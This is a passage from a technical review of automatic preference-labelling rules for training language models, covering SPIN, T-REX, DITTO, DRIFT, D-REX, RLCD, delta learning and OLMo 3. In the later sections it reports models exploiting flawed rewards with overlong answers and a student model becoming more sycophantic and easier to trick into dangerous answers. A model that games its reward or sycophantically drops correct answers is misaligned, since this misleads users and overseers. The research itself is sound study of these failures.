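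Preparing models with these human-against-model pairs greatly improved accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible ending to an everyday scene. It helped somewhat on comparisons of summaries, and results on a set of ethics questions were mixed. Askell and colleagues suspected that the results differed because machines had written all the wrong endings in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, but none of the ethics questions.

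Askell and colleagues' suspicion is consistent with the predictor having learned a shortcut, which is to recognise whether a person or a machine wrote the text. A predictor that could only spot machine text could score very well on HellaSwag without knowing which ending made sense. This skill would help less on the summaries, where both texts in a pair can be machine-written, and would not help on the ethics questions. The gains follow that order, though with only three kinds of test this could be a coincidence. Askell and colleagues didn't try a version of HellaSwag with wrong endings written by people, which would have settled the matter.

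The two-stage design limits the harm because the second stage trains on real labels, which can correct biases learned in the first. A reward model trained only on human-against-model pairs gets no such correction before it is used.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Source recognition is a problem for a reward model that should measure quality. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, made it the training goal. Their method, SPIN, trains a language model to tell the answers in a dataset from its own, and in doing so changes the model so that its answers become more like the dataset's. It needs only prompts with one good answer each. A round goes as follows:

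1. The current model, p_t, writes an answer y′ to each prompt x.
2. The program pairs y′ with the dataset's answer y and labels y as better.
3. A copy of the model trains on these pairs and becomes p_{t+1}.
4. The new model writes the losing answers for the next round.

The loss on one pair is

ℓ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), with z = λ log [p(y | x) / p_t(y | x)] − λ log [p(y′ | x) / p_t(y′ | x)]

where p is the model in training. This is the DPO loss, with λ in the place of β. The previous version of the model has two jobs: it is the frozen reference copy, and it supplies the losing answers. Chen and colleagues describe this as a game in which the new model tries to spot its predecessor's answers and the predecessor tries to pass for human.

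The pairs need new answers from the model each round. As the model improves, its old answers become easy to tell from the dataset's, and it learns less from comparing them. Chen and colleagues found that training longer on the first round's pairs never matched the result of a second round.

### Why SPIN stops at the level of its data

If training finds the best possible solution, the new model's probabilities are

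p_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ p_t(y | x) · [p_data(y | x) / p_t(y | x)]^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of the dataset's answers. The implicit reward is then log [p_data / p_t], the log-odds that an answer came from the dataset, apart from a constant. Suppose an answer is twice as common in the dataset as in the model's output. With λ = 1 the update doubles its probability, which is exactly right. With λ = 5 the update multiplies it by only 1.15. With λ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used in most rounds, the factor is 1,024 before rescaling, a huge overshoot. Their training ran for only two passes over the data per round, which presumably kept it far from this solution.

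Once the model writes exactly like the dataset, the best update is no update. Each pair could then just as well have occurred the other way round, with the same two texts and the opposite label. If a new model assigns the pair a gap of z, the average loss over the two orders is

½ [ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)]

This loss is 0.69 at z = 0 and 1.13 at z = 2, and it grows as z moves away from 0 in either direction. So it is lowest when the new model leaves the relative probabilities of the two texts unchanged. Chen and colleagues prove this for a broad class of loss functions.

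The same mathematics limits SPIN to the quality of its dataset, as the SPIN paper acknowledges. If excellent answers are more common in the model's output than in the dataset, the ratio p_data/p_t for those answers is below 1 and training makes them rarer, so a model that had overtaken its data would get worse. Problems can begin before that point, because as the model learns what is good about the dataset's answers, the remaining differences are increasingly matters of style, such as common openings or typical length, and training concentrates on those.

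Models wrote even the winning answers in the experiments, though Chen and colleagues call them human-annotated. The answers came from UltraChat, a set of about 1.4 million conversations that its makers produced with OpenAI's models. One example asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The dataset's answer begins "I don't have access to current data" and then names buses. The original model invented percentages for cars, bikes and walking. After training, it also opened with a disclaimer about its data, then described the transport network without figures. The new answer is more honest, and it also shows the model picking up another chatbot's phrasing.

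SPIN's good results therefore provide little evidence about whether human text is better than model text. They show that a small model can learn from a stronger model's answers. Sun and van der Schaar, and later Wiliński and colleagues, openly used model-written answers in the same way.

### SPIN's results over several rounds

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate the answers in UltraChat, and reused 50,000 of those answers. A group at Nanjing University and Alibaba later re-ran SPIN with a broader set of tests, on Mistral-7B in *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and on Zephyr in *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The table gives average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

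| Round | Original, Zephyr, six tests | Re-run, Zephyr, ten tests | Re-run, Mistral, ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 38.56 | 48.42 |
| 1 | 60.80 | 40.07 | 48.51 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 39.84 | 47.82 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 41.14 | 49.33 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 40.92 | 48.61 |
| 5 | – | 40.62 | 48.57 |

In the original experiment, SPIN gained five points. By the second round it had passed the 61.31 reached by DPO training on 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4. The largest gains were on school mathematics, from 26.76 to 38.97, and on a test of resisting common falsehoods, from 43.73 to 54.90. Each round added less than the one before, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the model was approaching its limit. But they also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the third and fourth rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the fourth, so the model could hardly have moved far at the end.

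The re-runs are less favourable to SPIN. Both averages peak in the third round and then fall, and the largest gain on Mistral is under one point. Plain imitation did about as well. In the Zephyr re-run, imitating the same 50,000 answers gave 40.65, half a point below SPIN's peak, and imitating all 200,000 gave 42.01. In contrast, Chen and colleagues found that another pass of imitation lowered their average to 57.23. The results differ even on the school mathematics test that both groups used, where further imitation gave 25.85 in one study and 42.25 in the other, so some difference in their training set-ups must have a large effect.

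Both re-runs come from one team that was proposing replacements for SPIN, so they aren't independent, and the team had little reason to tune SPIN well. Still, its measurements revealed a fault in the method itself. The loss depends only on the gap between two answers, and that gap can move in favour of the dataset's answer while both answers become less likely. Suppose the dataset's answer starts with a log-probability of −100 and the model's own answer with −80, and training lowers them to −105 and −100. The gap has moved 15 points in favour of the dataset's answer, so the loss has fallen. But the model is now less likely to write the dataset's answer, and its own answer is still more probable. Wang and colleagues saw the implicit reward of the dataset's answers decline in this way on Mistral. On Zephyr, the dataset's answer had a higher implicit reward but a lower probability in nearly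 half of the training examples.

Wang and colleagues attribute the late fall in scores to the loss becoming constant once the two texts match, so that any model minimises it. This is exactly true when the two answers are identical word for word. If only their distributions match, the expected loss still favours the unchanged model, as the calculation with ½ [ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)] shows. But each round has only one sampled answer per prompt, so the model can lower its loss by learning chance differences between those particular answers. This may account for some of the fall.

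The team's remedies give the model another training signal. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* adds comparisons that rank the model's current answers above those it wrote before this training began, and Zephyr's average score rose every round, reaching 43.47. *SPACE* scores each answer separately as real or machine-made, so the dataset's answers must become more likely in absolute terms, and Mistral reached 52.43. Both methods still assume that the dataset's answers are the best.

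### Whether readers still prefer human text

The rule's accuracy for text depends on who judges. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading American creative-writing programmes to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. Then 28 readers with the same training as the writers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 blind judgements, each a choice between a human and an AI excerpt.

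The study gives its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. In a forced choice each win for one text is a loss for the other, so if the AI excerpt wins with probability p, the odds ratio is

OR = [p / (1 − p)]²

The trained readers' ratio of 0.13 for writing quality means that the AI excerpt won about 27% of the time. Converted in this way, the ratios give the share of pairs in which the human excerpt won, which is also the accuracy of the rule:

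| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained readers, writing quality | 73% | 42% |
| Trained readers, closeness to the author's style | 71% | 26% |
| General readers, writing quality | 43% | 30% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 49% | 20% |

With prompted AI, the rule that human work is better matches trained readers' preferences nearly three times in four. For general readers, it is wrong more often than right on quality and no better than chance on style. However, general readers' agreement with one another on quality was only 0.08, barely above chance, compared with 0.41 for trained readers. No single label could represent such varied preferences well.

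Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference as well. For 30 of the authors, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works, at a median cost of $81, including generating the text. Both kinds of readers then preferred the AI on both questions. With all readers pooled, 28 of the 30 fine-tuned models won more than half their comparisons on quality.

The study also provides evidence on whether judges care about what distinguishes AI writing from human writing. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among trained readers, a prompted excerpt's odds of winning on style were about six times lower at the top of the detector's scale than at the bottom. Clichés explained around a sixth of this effect. For these readers, then, machine style is partly a sign of bad writing, and a reward model that learned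 to tell human from AI writing by style would pick up some of what they care about. General readers didn't mark down detectable AI text, so the same reward model would be measuring something irrelevant to their judgments.

The human excerpts were imitations by skilled but mostly little-known writers. A developer who applied the rule would label the famous author's own pages as winners, and Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't compare those pages with the AI's writing. The fine-tuned models were also trained on those pages. Human text can evidently be excellent material to imitate even where the label "human beats model" would be wrong.

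The assumption became unreliable earlier on more ordinary tasks. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), crowd workers compared human answers from existing datasets with GPT-4's on tasks such as dialogue, summarising and common-sense questions. They often preferred GPT-4's answers, and even those of the older GPT-3.5. Workers who chose a model's answer said it was longer, more elegantly written and more informative, while those who chose the human answer tended to like its brevity. Some of this preference may reflect the known bias towards long answers, and people who write answers for a dataset have little reason to polish them. But a developer who assumes that human answers are better would use this kind of dataset as the source of the preferred answers.

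The rule is therefore wrong more often than right for crowd workers on many everyday language tasks, for general readers judging the quality of short literary prose, and for trained readers once a model has been trained on the author's work. Its best result, 73% among trained readers, is also the figure most likely to be out of date, because the three prompted models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them several times. A developer can check the rule before relying on it by asking the intended judges to compare human answers with the current model's. With 200 pairs, the estimate of q is accurate to within about seven percentage points.

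## The assumption that later or stronger models beat earlier or weaker ones

Once a model writes as well as people do, developers can no longer assume that human text is the better half of a pair. They can instead compare a model's later outputs with its earlier ones, a large model's answers with a small one's, or normal behaviour with deliberately spoiled behaviour. Zhou and Xu's checkpoint rule was one such comparison. These labels require only computing time, and the supply is unlimited because a worse version of something is easy to make.

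How often such a rule is right depends on how far apart the two sources are, relative to how much each one varies. Suppose the quality of both sources' outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the better source leads by d on average. A random output from the better source then wins with probability

q = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of a tenth of a standard deviation gives q = 0.53, half a standard deviation gives 0.64, and two give 0.92. The rules therefore work best with sources that are far apart. But a wide gap in quality usually brings differences in length and style with it, and a model can learn those instead.

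### Ranking by time

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, a method for learning from poor demonstrations. T-REX takes ranked recordings of an agent and trains a reward network with the usual cross-entropy loss, using the ranking in place of a judge's choices. It then trains a new agent on the learned reward. A person can supply the ranking, but if the recordings come from an agent that was still learning, T-REX can instead label each later attempt as better than each earlier one.

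An agent trained on a ranking can do better than one trained by imitation. Suppose three recorded runs reach 1, 2 and 3 metres per second and are ranked by speed. An agent that imitates the best run reaches 3. A reward fitted to the ranking rises with speed, and nothing in the data makes it level off at 3, so an agent trained on it may reach 6. On simulated running and hopping robots, T-REX's agents did significantly better than their demonstrations with every set of recordings. The rankings in those tests came from the true reward, so the results support the extrapolation but not the assumption that later runs are better. Brown and colleagues also found that T-REX could infer a task by watching a learner's uneven progress.

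DITTO, which Shaikh and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), combines the order in time with a few samples of a user's own writing. In each round the model writes its own texts for the same prompts, and the program applies a fixed order:

user's demonstration ≻ current model's text ≻ earlier versions' text

This turns very little human text into many pairs. One demonstration and ten texts from each of three versions of the model produce 30 pairs in which the demonstration wins and 300 in which a newer version beats an older one. The 300 are correct only if each round of training brought the model closer to the user's style.

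In a user study, participants wrote demonstrations for emails of their own choosing, such as a request to an adviser for feedback, and then compared the output of five methods. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons. Imitating the demonstrations won 55.5%, putting examples in the prompt 51.6%, prompts that the participants refined themselves 46.9%, and a plain prompt 27.3%. The participants were the right judges because the aim was to write as they do. But they judged the finished model, and its lead over imitation could come from the training pairs that ranked demonstrations above model output just as easily as from those that ranked later versions of the model above earlier ones.

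*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses answers that drew complaints from real users as the losers. They came from about 89,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT, in which a GPT-4-based method had found dissatisfied users in 12% and satisfied ones in 5%. In each round, the model being trained writes new winners after reading the whole conversation, including the complaint, and an instruction to do better. This assumes that a second attempt made with feedback is better than a first attempt that annoyed the user.

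Two rounds with about 11,000 complaints raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on WildBench, a test built from difficult user requests, from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but more than half of that gain came from a warm-up on 491 conversations in which a dissatisfied user became satisfied. Even here, the newer version wasn't always better, as the 14-billion-parameter model's win rate fell from 48.6% to 45.3% in the second round.

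A comparison run suggests that the complaints matter. It produced winners in the same way, but the current model also wrote the losers, without seeing the complaint. The 7-billion-parameter model then scored 46.2 on WildBench, below its starting score. However, the run also changed which model wrote the losers. In DRIFT, ChatGPT wrote all the losers and Qwen wrote all the winners, so a model could fit the labels by telling ChatGPT's responses from Qwen's.

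### When later work is not better

Training improves whatever the loss rewards, and other abilities can decline at the same time. The developers of OLMo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, published its scores after each stage of its later training in *Olmo 3* (2025). For the 7-billion-parameter chat model they include:

| Test | After imitation | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
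|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Recalling facts (PopQA) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |

A program that labelled the last training stage's answers as winners would usually be right on mathematics, but on questions of fact it would favour the stage with the lowest score. The fall in the PopQA score looks like forgetting, since the last stage concentrated on mathematics, code, instructions and chat.

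Overfitting can reverse progress within a single training stage. When the OLMo team varied the number of preference pairs, scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. No stopping point was best for every skill, so ranking versions by age would start to produce errors at a different point for each.

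A flawed reward does more damage to this kind of rule. In another OLMo experiment, the model trained only on instructions that a program can check, and its score for following instructions rose while its AlpacaEval score fell. In a more extreme case, Wiliński and colleagues' model gave answers nearly three times as long because its reward favoured long ones. A rule based on time labels the versions that exploit the reward most as the winners. Their texts also share the exploited feature, so the errors are systematic and a reward model can easily learn them.

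### Deliberate handicaps

A developer can also make one side worse on purpose, which gives more control than waiting for a model to improve. D-REX, from *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), does this for robots and games:

1. It trains an agent to imitate unranked demonstrations.
2. It runs this agent several times, replacing more and more of its actions with random ones.
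3. It ranks the runs from least noise to most.
4. It learns a reward from the ranking, as T-REX does.

The method assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes the imitator steadily worse, until it acts at random. If so, we can tell from the effects of noise which parts of the behaviour matter. Suppose a walking robot also happens to hold its head up. Under noise it slows down and falls, but its head stays up for as long as it stands. Speed then separates good runs from bad ones much better than head position does. The reward therefore gives speed more weight, whereas plain imitation would copy both.

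The same reasoning shows how the rule can fail. Noise disrupts precise behavior whether or not it matters to the task. If the demonstrator made a precise but pointless gesture, it would disappear as noise increased, and the learned reward function would reward it. Noisy runs are also jerky, so a reward model can rank them correctly by smoothness alone. In a simulator, researchers can check the order by measuring the true return at each noise level, but they usually can't measure it on a real robot.

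For text, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, compared answers from models of different sizes with different prompts. The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) summarises their method, ALMoST, as assuming that larger models that see more and better examples in the prompt tend to give better answers. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on these comparisons. They used it first to produce good answers for a new model to imitate, and then as the reward in reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat open models of the time that had learned from human-written answers or from the outputs of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Changing size and examples together widens the gap in quality between answers, which makes the labels more accurate. But examples also set the format of an answer, and a reward model can learn to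 recognise the format.

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses one model and changes only the prompt. One prompt encourages the model to follow a principle, such as being harmless, and the other encourages it to violate the principle. The answer to the first prompt is labelled the winner. Because both answers come from the same model, differences in habits between large and small models don't affect the comparison. The opposite prompts also make the answers differ more than two ordinary samples would, which Yang and colleagues expected to give cleaner labels. RLCD beat training on an AI judge's choices in harmlessness, helpfulness and story outlining.

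*Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the opposite prompts don't guarantee that the intended winner is better. A model may misunderstand its instructions, and chance affects every answer it writes. The paper's method, DLMA, therefore has the model score both answers, again with contrasting prompts. This can catch mislabelled pairs, but the label then depends partly on the model's own judgement, like a pseudo-label. Scoring also wouldn't prevent problems caused by exaggeration. If a model trying to be harmful writes exaggeratedly harmful answers, the labels are correct, but a reward model trained on them may recognise only exaggerated harm.

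### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the preferred answer in a pair only needs to be better than the other one. They claim that a model can improve by training on pairs in which both answers are worse than what it already writes, even if imitating the better answer would make it worse.

The paper's simplest experiment measured an answer's quality by its number of bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training, and every answer in the table below had fewer.

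| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation made the model worse, bringing it closer to the level of the examples. Preference training moved it in the preferred direction, but so far that almost every word became a heading. The result supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that a label such as "3 beats 2" doesn't specify how far the model should move in that direction.

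In a second experiment, on general ability, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 50,000 prompts and labelled its answers as better than those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model then trained on these pairs, so every preferred answer was its own. Its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. The score fell to 62.7 when the model was trained to imitate its own answers instead, and to 63.2 when the labels were reversed. The gain is small, but the result with reversed labels rules out the possibility that any preference training would have helped.

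The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented chat model that had finished imitation training. For about 265,000 prompts, a small model wrote the winning answer and an even smaller model from the same family wrote the losing one. The baseline was Tülu 3's original preference data, which used answers from models with around 70 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of labels from GPT-4o. The scores are averages over eleven tests.

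| Pairs used in training | Winners' author | Losers' author | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's original data | – | – | 63.0 |

The 3B and 1.5B Qwen models together produced a better student than the far more expensive data did, and the student's average score was well above both of theirs. The averages include some ordinary learning from a stronger model. On MATH, the 3B Qwen model scored 63.1 and Tülu only 31.2, so the hypothesis isn't needed to explain Tülu's rise to 42.6. Instruction following gives clearer evidence, because the two Qwen models scored 64.0 and 44.2, both below Tülu's 71.3, and Tülu still rose to 78.6.

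Geng and colleagues then paired seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in all 21 ways and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The student model's score rose as the gap between the two models' average ratings widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the winning answers mattered little once it matched the student's level. The student got worse with two pairings, the 72B model over the 32B and the 72B over the 14B. In both, the losing answers came from a model much stronger than the student, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this trained the student to avoid good answers.

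### How often the rules are right

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same pairs gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 with the size rule. But GPT-4 itself agrees with human annotators only about 65% of the time, by an estimate that Geng and colleagues cite. If the errors of the rule and the judge were unrelated, the rule would agree with people on

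0.805 × 0.65 + 0.195 × 0.35 = 59%

of pairs. The true figure is probably higher, because both are likely to be right about the obvious cases. Still, 80.5% shows how well model size predicts an AI judge's choice, and the judge has biases of its own.

For the other rules except D-REX, the evidence in the table is about the finished model or agent. This tests the rules less directly, because training can succeed despite many wrong labels. For D-REX, the table gives only the reasoning behind the rule.

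| Method | Assumption | Evidence, with label accuracy where known | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX, ranked by time | Later attempts beat earlier ones | Agents outscored their demonstrations, with rankings from the true reward | The learner stops improving or exploits its reward |
| DITTO | User's text beats the current model's, which beats earlier versions' | Users chose the finished model's text in 68.8% of comparisons | A round of training moves the model away from the user's style |
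| DRIFT | A new attempt beats an answer that drew a complaint | Higher scores on two chat benchmarks | The labels also separate two authors |
| D-REX | Less noise beats more | Intuition about which features survive noise | Noise removes delicate but irrelevant behaviour |
| ALMoST | Larger models with more and better examples win | Finished model beat others trained on human or InstructGPT answers | The reward model learns size or format |
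| RLCD | An encouraging prompt beats an opposite one | Finished model beat one trained on AI-judge labels in three tasks | The model ignores or exaggerates the prompt |
| Delta learning | A larger model beats a smaller one of the same family | 80.5% agreement with GPT-4o | The student copies every difference between the two models |

### Why the difference can point beyond both teachers

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Every model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction and the correct one, θ*. An angle of 36° means 80% accuracy, 54° means 70% and 72° means 60%. Two teachers label random inputs, and the student trains to prefer the better teacher's labels to the worse one's. On average, each step moves the student along the difference between the teachers' directions.

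Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles between θ* and the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Let e₀, e_c and e_r be the parts of their directions at right angles to θ*, which represent their errors. The student improves, if training stops in time, whenever

κ = (α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀ ⟨e₀, e_c − e_r⟩ > 0

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which measures how far two directions agree. The first term is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however weak both are. The second term matters only if the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's own errors. Random directions in a large space are almost at right angles, so this term is usually tiny. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of random teacher pairs would help in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions.

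The guarantee covers the direction of change, not its size. With these three accuracies, and with errors all at right angles to one another, training raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only 80.2% at the best stopping point. If training continues indefinitely, accuracy falls to 57%, below both teachers. If the two teachers make the same kind of error, subtraction cancels most of it, and the student reaches 87% at the best stopping point. This may be one reason pairs from a single model family work well.

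Real models' errors aren't random, however. The models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so a student and its teachers often have the same faults. If the larger teacher has more of a fault than the smaller one, and the student already has some of it, the second term in κ grows, and training then strengthens the fault.

### Delta learning in OLMo 3

The OLMo team assumed that a larger model beats a smaller one when they made 200,000 pairs for the version of OLMo 3 that reasons before answering. Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response in each pair, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The team used this method because few open models publish their reasoning, which made it hard to assemble a varied pool of models whose responses an AI judge could compare.

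Training a development model to imitate the 32B model's answers lowered its average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, and its score fell on every test. Training it to prefer those same answers to the 0.6B model's raised the average to 72.9. The 32B model scored 83.2 on the same tests, so this isn't a case of learning from two weak teachers, but it does confirm that preference training can help when imitating the preferred answers hurts. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 74.1 with preference training and 71.9 without it, each in a single run.

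According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), the chat version used a mixture of 125,000 pairs from the size rule, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 from longer conversations. The OLMo team compared the two main sources on nine tests, two of which appear separately here.

| Preference data | Average | Difficult reasoning (BBH) | Following instructions |
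|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| Judged pairs from OLMo 2 | 55.5 | 55.6 | 84.5 |
| New judged pairs, with better judge and authors | 55.4 | 51.2 | 80.8 |
| New judged pairs, with weak authors added and the worst answer as loser | 57.4 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Size rule | 57.6 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
| Size rule and judged pairs | 60.4 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

Using a better judge and better models to write the answers brought no improvement over the older data, probably because all the answers were now good, so the pairs had little contrast. Deliberately adding bad answers fixed this. The size rule did as well as the improved judged data on average, but it made the model worse at following instructions. The OLMo team describe the two sources as complementary, and the combination scored highest. About two thirds of its lead over the size rule came from a single test, BBH, so the advantage may be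 narrower than the average suggests.

### What else the student learns

Larger and smaller models differ in more than quality, and a preference label based on model size reflects all of those differences. Length is the easiest to measure. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the winning responses were shorter on average (709 tokens against 777), possibly because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. In OLMo 3's pairs labeled by model size, the larger model tended to write more, and in a fifth of the pairs the winner was at least 564 tokens longer.

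The OLMo team responded by removing chat pairs whose lengths differed by more than 100 tokens. The filtered data produced a more concise model, which almost always did better in the team's informal tests. It scored lower in mathematics at first but higher overall after reinforcement learning. That stage limited answer length, and a concise model can perhaps do more within the limit.

Removing the length difference doesn't fully solve the problem. Curci and colleagues generated pairs with several combinations of models. The larger model's answer was longer in 82% of pairs from two Qwen models and 87% from two Gemma models. It was longer in only 48% of pairs from OLMo 2's 7B and 1B versions, but those pairs still gave poor results. Averaged over all the combinations, data that preferred the larger model's answer lowered a small OLMo 2 model's score by 0.1 points, while judged data from many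 authors raised it by 4.8.

Matching the overall frequency of a stylistic feature may not help either. Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its mathematics answers and 20% of its chat answers, and the smaller model does the reverse. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, both models use bold half the time, so bold text doesn't predict the winner across the whole dataset. But within each kind of prompt, whether an answer uses bold predicts the winner with 80% accuracy. A language model receives the prompt as input, so it can learn to favor bold text in mathematics answers and disfavor it in chat answers.

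Curci and colleagues also used data from nine models, which should weaken such cues. This raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for one student and from 0.6 to 1.5 for another, but judged data still did much better. Their results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who matched judged data using a single pair of models. In some of Curci and colleagues' combinations, such as Gemma 27B over 9B, the model that wrote the losing responses may have been too strong for the student. That can't explain the failures when Qwen3-0.6B wrote the losing responses, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

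The student can also pick up harmful traits. Geng and colleagues' best model became much easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and its average on three tests of resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The 3B Qwen model that wrote the winners scored 57.6 on these tests and the 1.5B model scored 71.1, so the label "larger is better" was wrong about resistance. This can't be the whole cause, because training on Llama pairs also lowered resistance, to 82.0, even though the larger Llama was the more resistant of the two.

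Blank and colleagues found clearer evidence in tests of sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. They asked OLMo-3-7B 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged it with phrases such as "Are you sure?". It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Training on the size-rule pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. Training on the same pairs reversed, with the 0.6B model's answers labeled as better, lowered the rate to 0.6%.

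The training data contained almost no examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn. A search found just 11 in which a user corrected a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Winning answers agreed with users no more often than losing ones. When only one of two answers accepted a user's false claim, that answer lost about nine times in ten. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible didn't reduce the sycophancy.

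The difference between the two models that wrote the answers did predict the student's increase in sycophancy. Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of models, and the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This may be because in DPO, as in SPIN, the implicit reward that best fits the labels is the log-odds that the winners' author, here the larger model, wrote the answer. Training therefore moves the student towards whatever is typical of the larger model, apparently including sycophancy, even if no single answer displays it. Training the student only to imitate the winning answers produced less than half the increase, so most of it came from the contrast with the losing answers.

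Pairs that an AI judge had chosen from many models' answers also caused less than half the increase. Blank and colleagues repeated the comparison on Tülu 3, where the original judged data had slightly lowered sycophancy. Training on new answers to the same prompts, with Qwen3-32B's labelled better than Qwen3-0.6B's, more than doubled sycophancy. They recommend pairing models with similar levels of sycophancy, which in practice means letting a judge choose from a large pool. A developer who prefers the cheaper method of labelling the larger model's answer as better would have to test both models for every trait that matters, because reading the pairs may not reveal the trait.

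## Models that label their own new answers, round after round

A judge that reads both answers avoids the problems of labelling by source, and using the model being trained as the judge takes the fewest resources. In the methods below, one model writes several answers to a prompt, decides which are better, trains on that decision, and then repeats the cycle with new answers.

### A loop in which labels and data change together

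One round goes as follows:

1. A developer supplies prompts without answers.
2. The current model writes two or more answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. The same model chooses a winner and a loser.
4. A copy of the model trains on these pairs, usually with DPO, while the current model serves as the frozen reference.
5. The trained copy replaces the current model and answers the next set of prompts.

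When a model labels its own new answers, its mistakes affect the texts it judges next. If it wrongly favours long answers, training makes its own answers longer, and in the next round it picks the longest of those. In SSRM, the reward model's mistakes had no such effect because the pairs stayed the same from round to round and only their labels could change. SURF is an intermediate case because the agent's behaviour changes along with the reward model, but a teacher keeps judging the new behaviour.

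Writing new answers also has the advantage that the pairs always contain the kind of answer the model currently writes, whereas pairs from a fixed collection become less relevant as the model's answers change.

### Spreading 2,000 labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced SPA in *Spread Preference Annotation*. The method starts with 2,000 labelled comparisons, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback. Kim and colleagues describe these as human labels, although an AI judge supplied UltraFeedback's preferences. A Mistral-7B model trained to imitate chat answers first trains on the 2,000 comparisons with DPO. It then writes two answers to each new prompt over three rounds of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 prompts.

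The answer with the higher implicit reward becomes the winner. The reference for this reward is π_init, the model before any preference training. In the first round, the difference between the current model and π_init comes entirely from the 2,000 comparisons, so the label extends the preferences in them to new answers. In later rounds, the difference also includes what the model has learned from its own labels.

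The comparison with π_init matters. Kim and colleagues took the first-round model and tried several ways of labelling the second-round pairs. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Labels for the second round | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 10.57 | 11.89 |
| Implicit reward, relative to the initial model | 15.08 | 19.56 |
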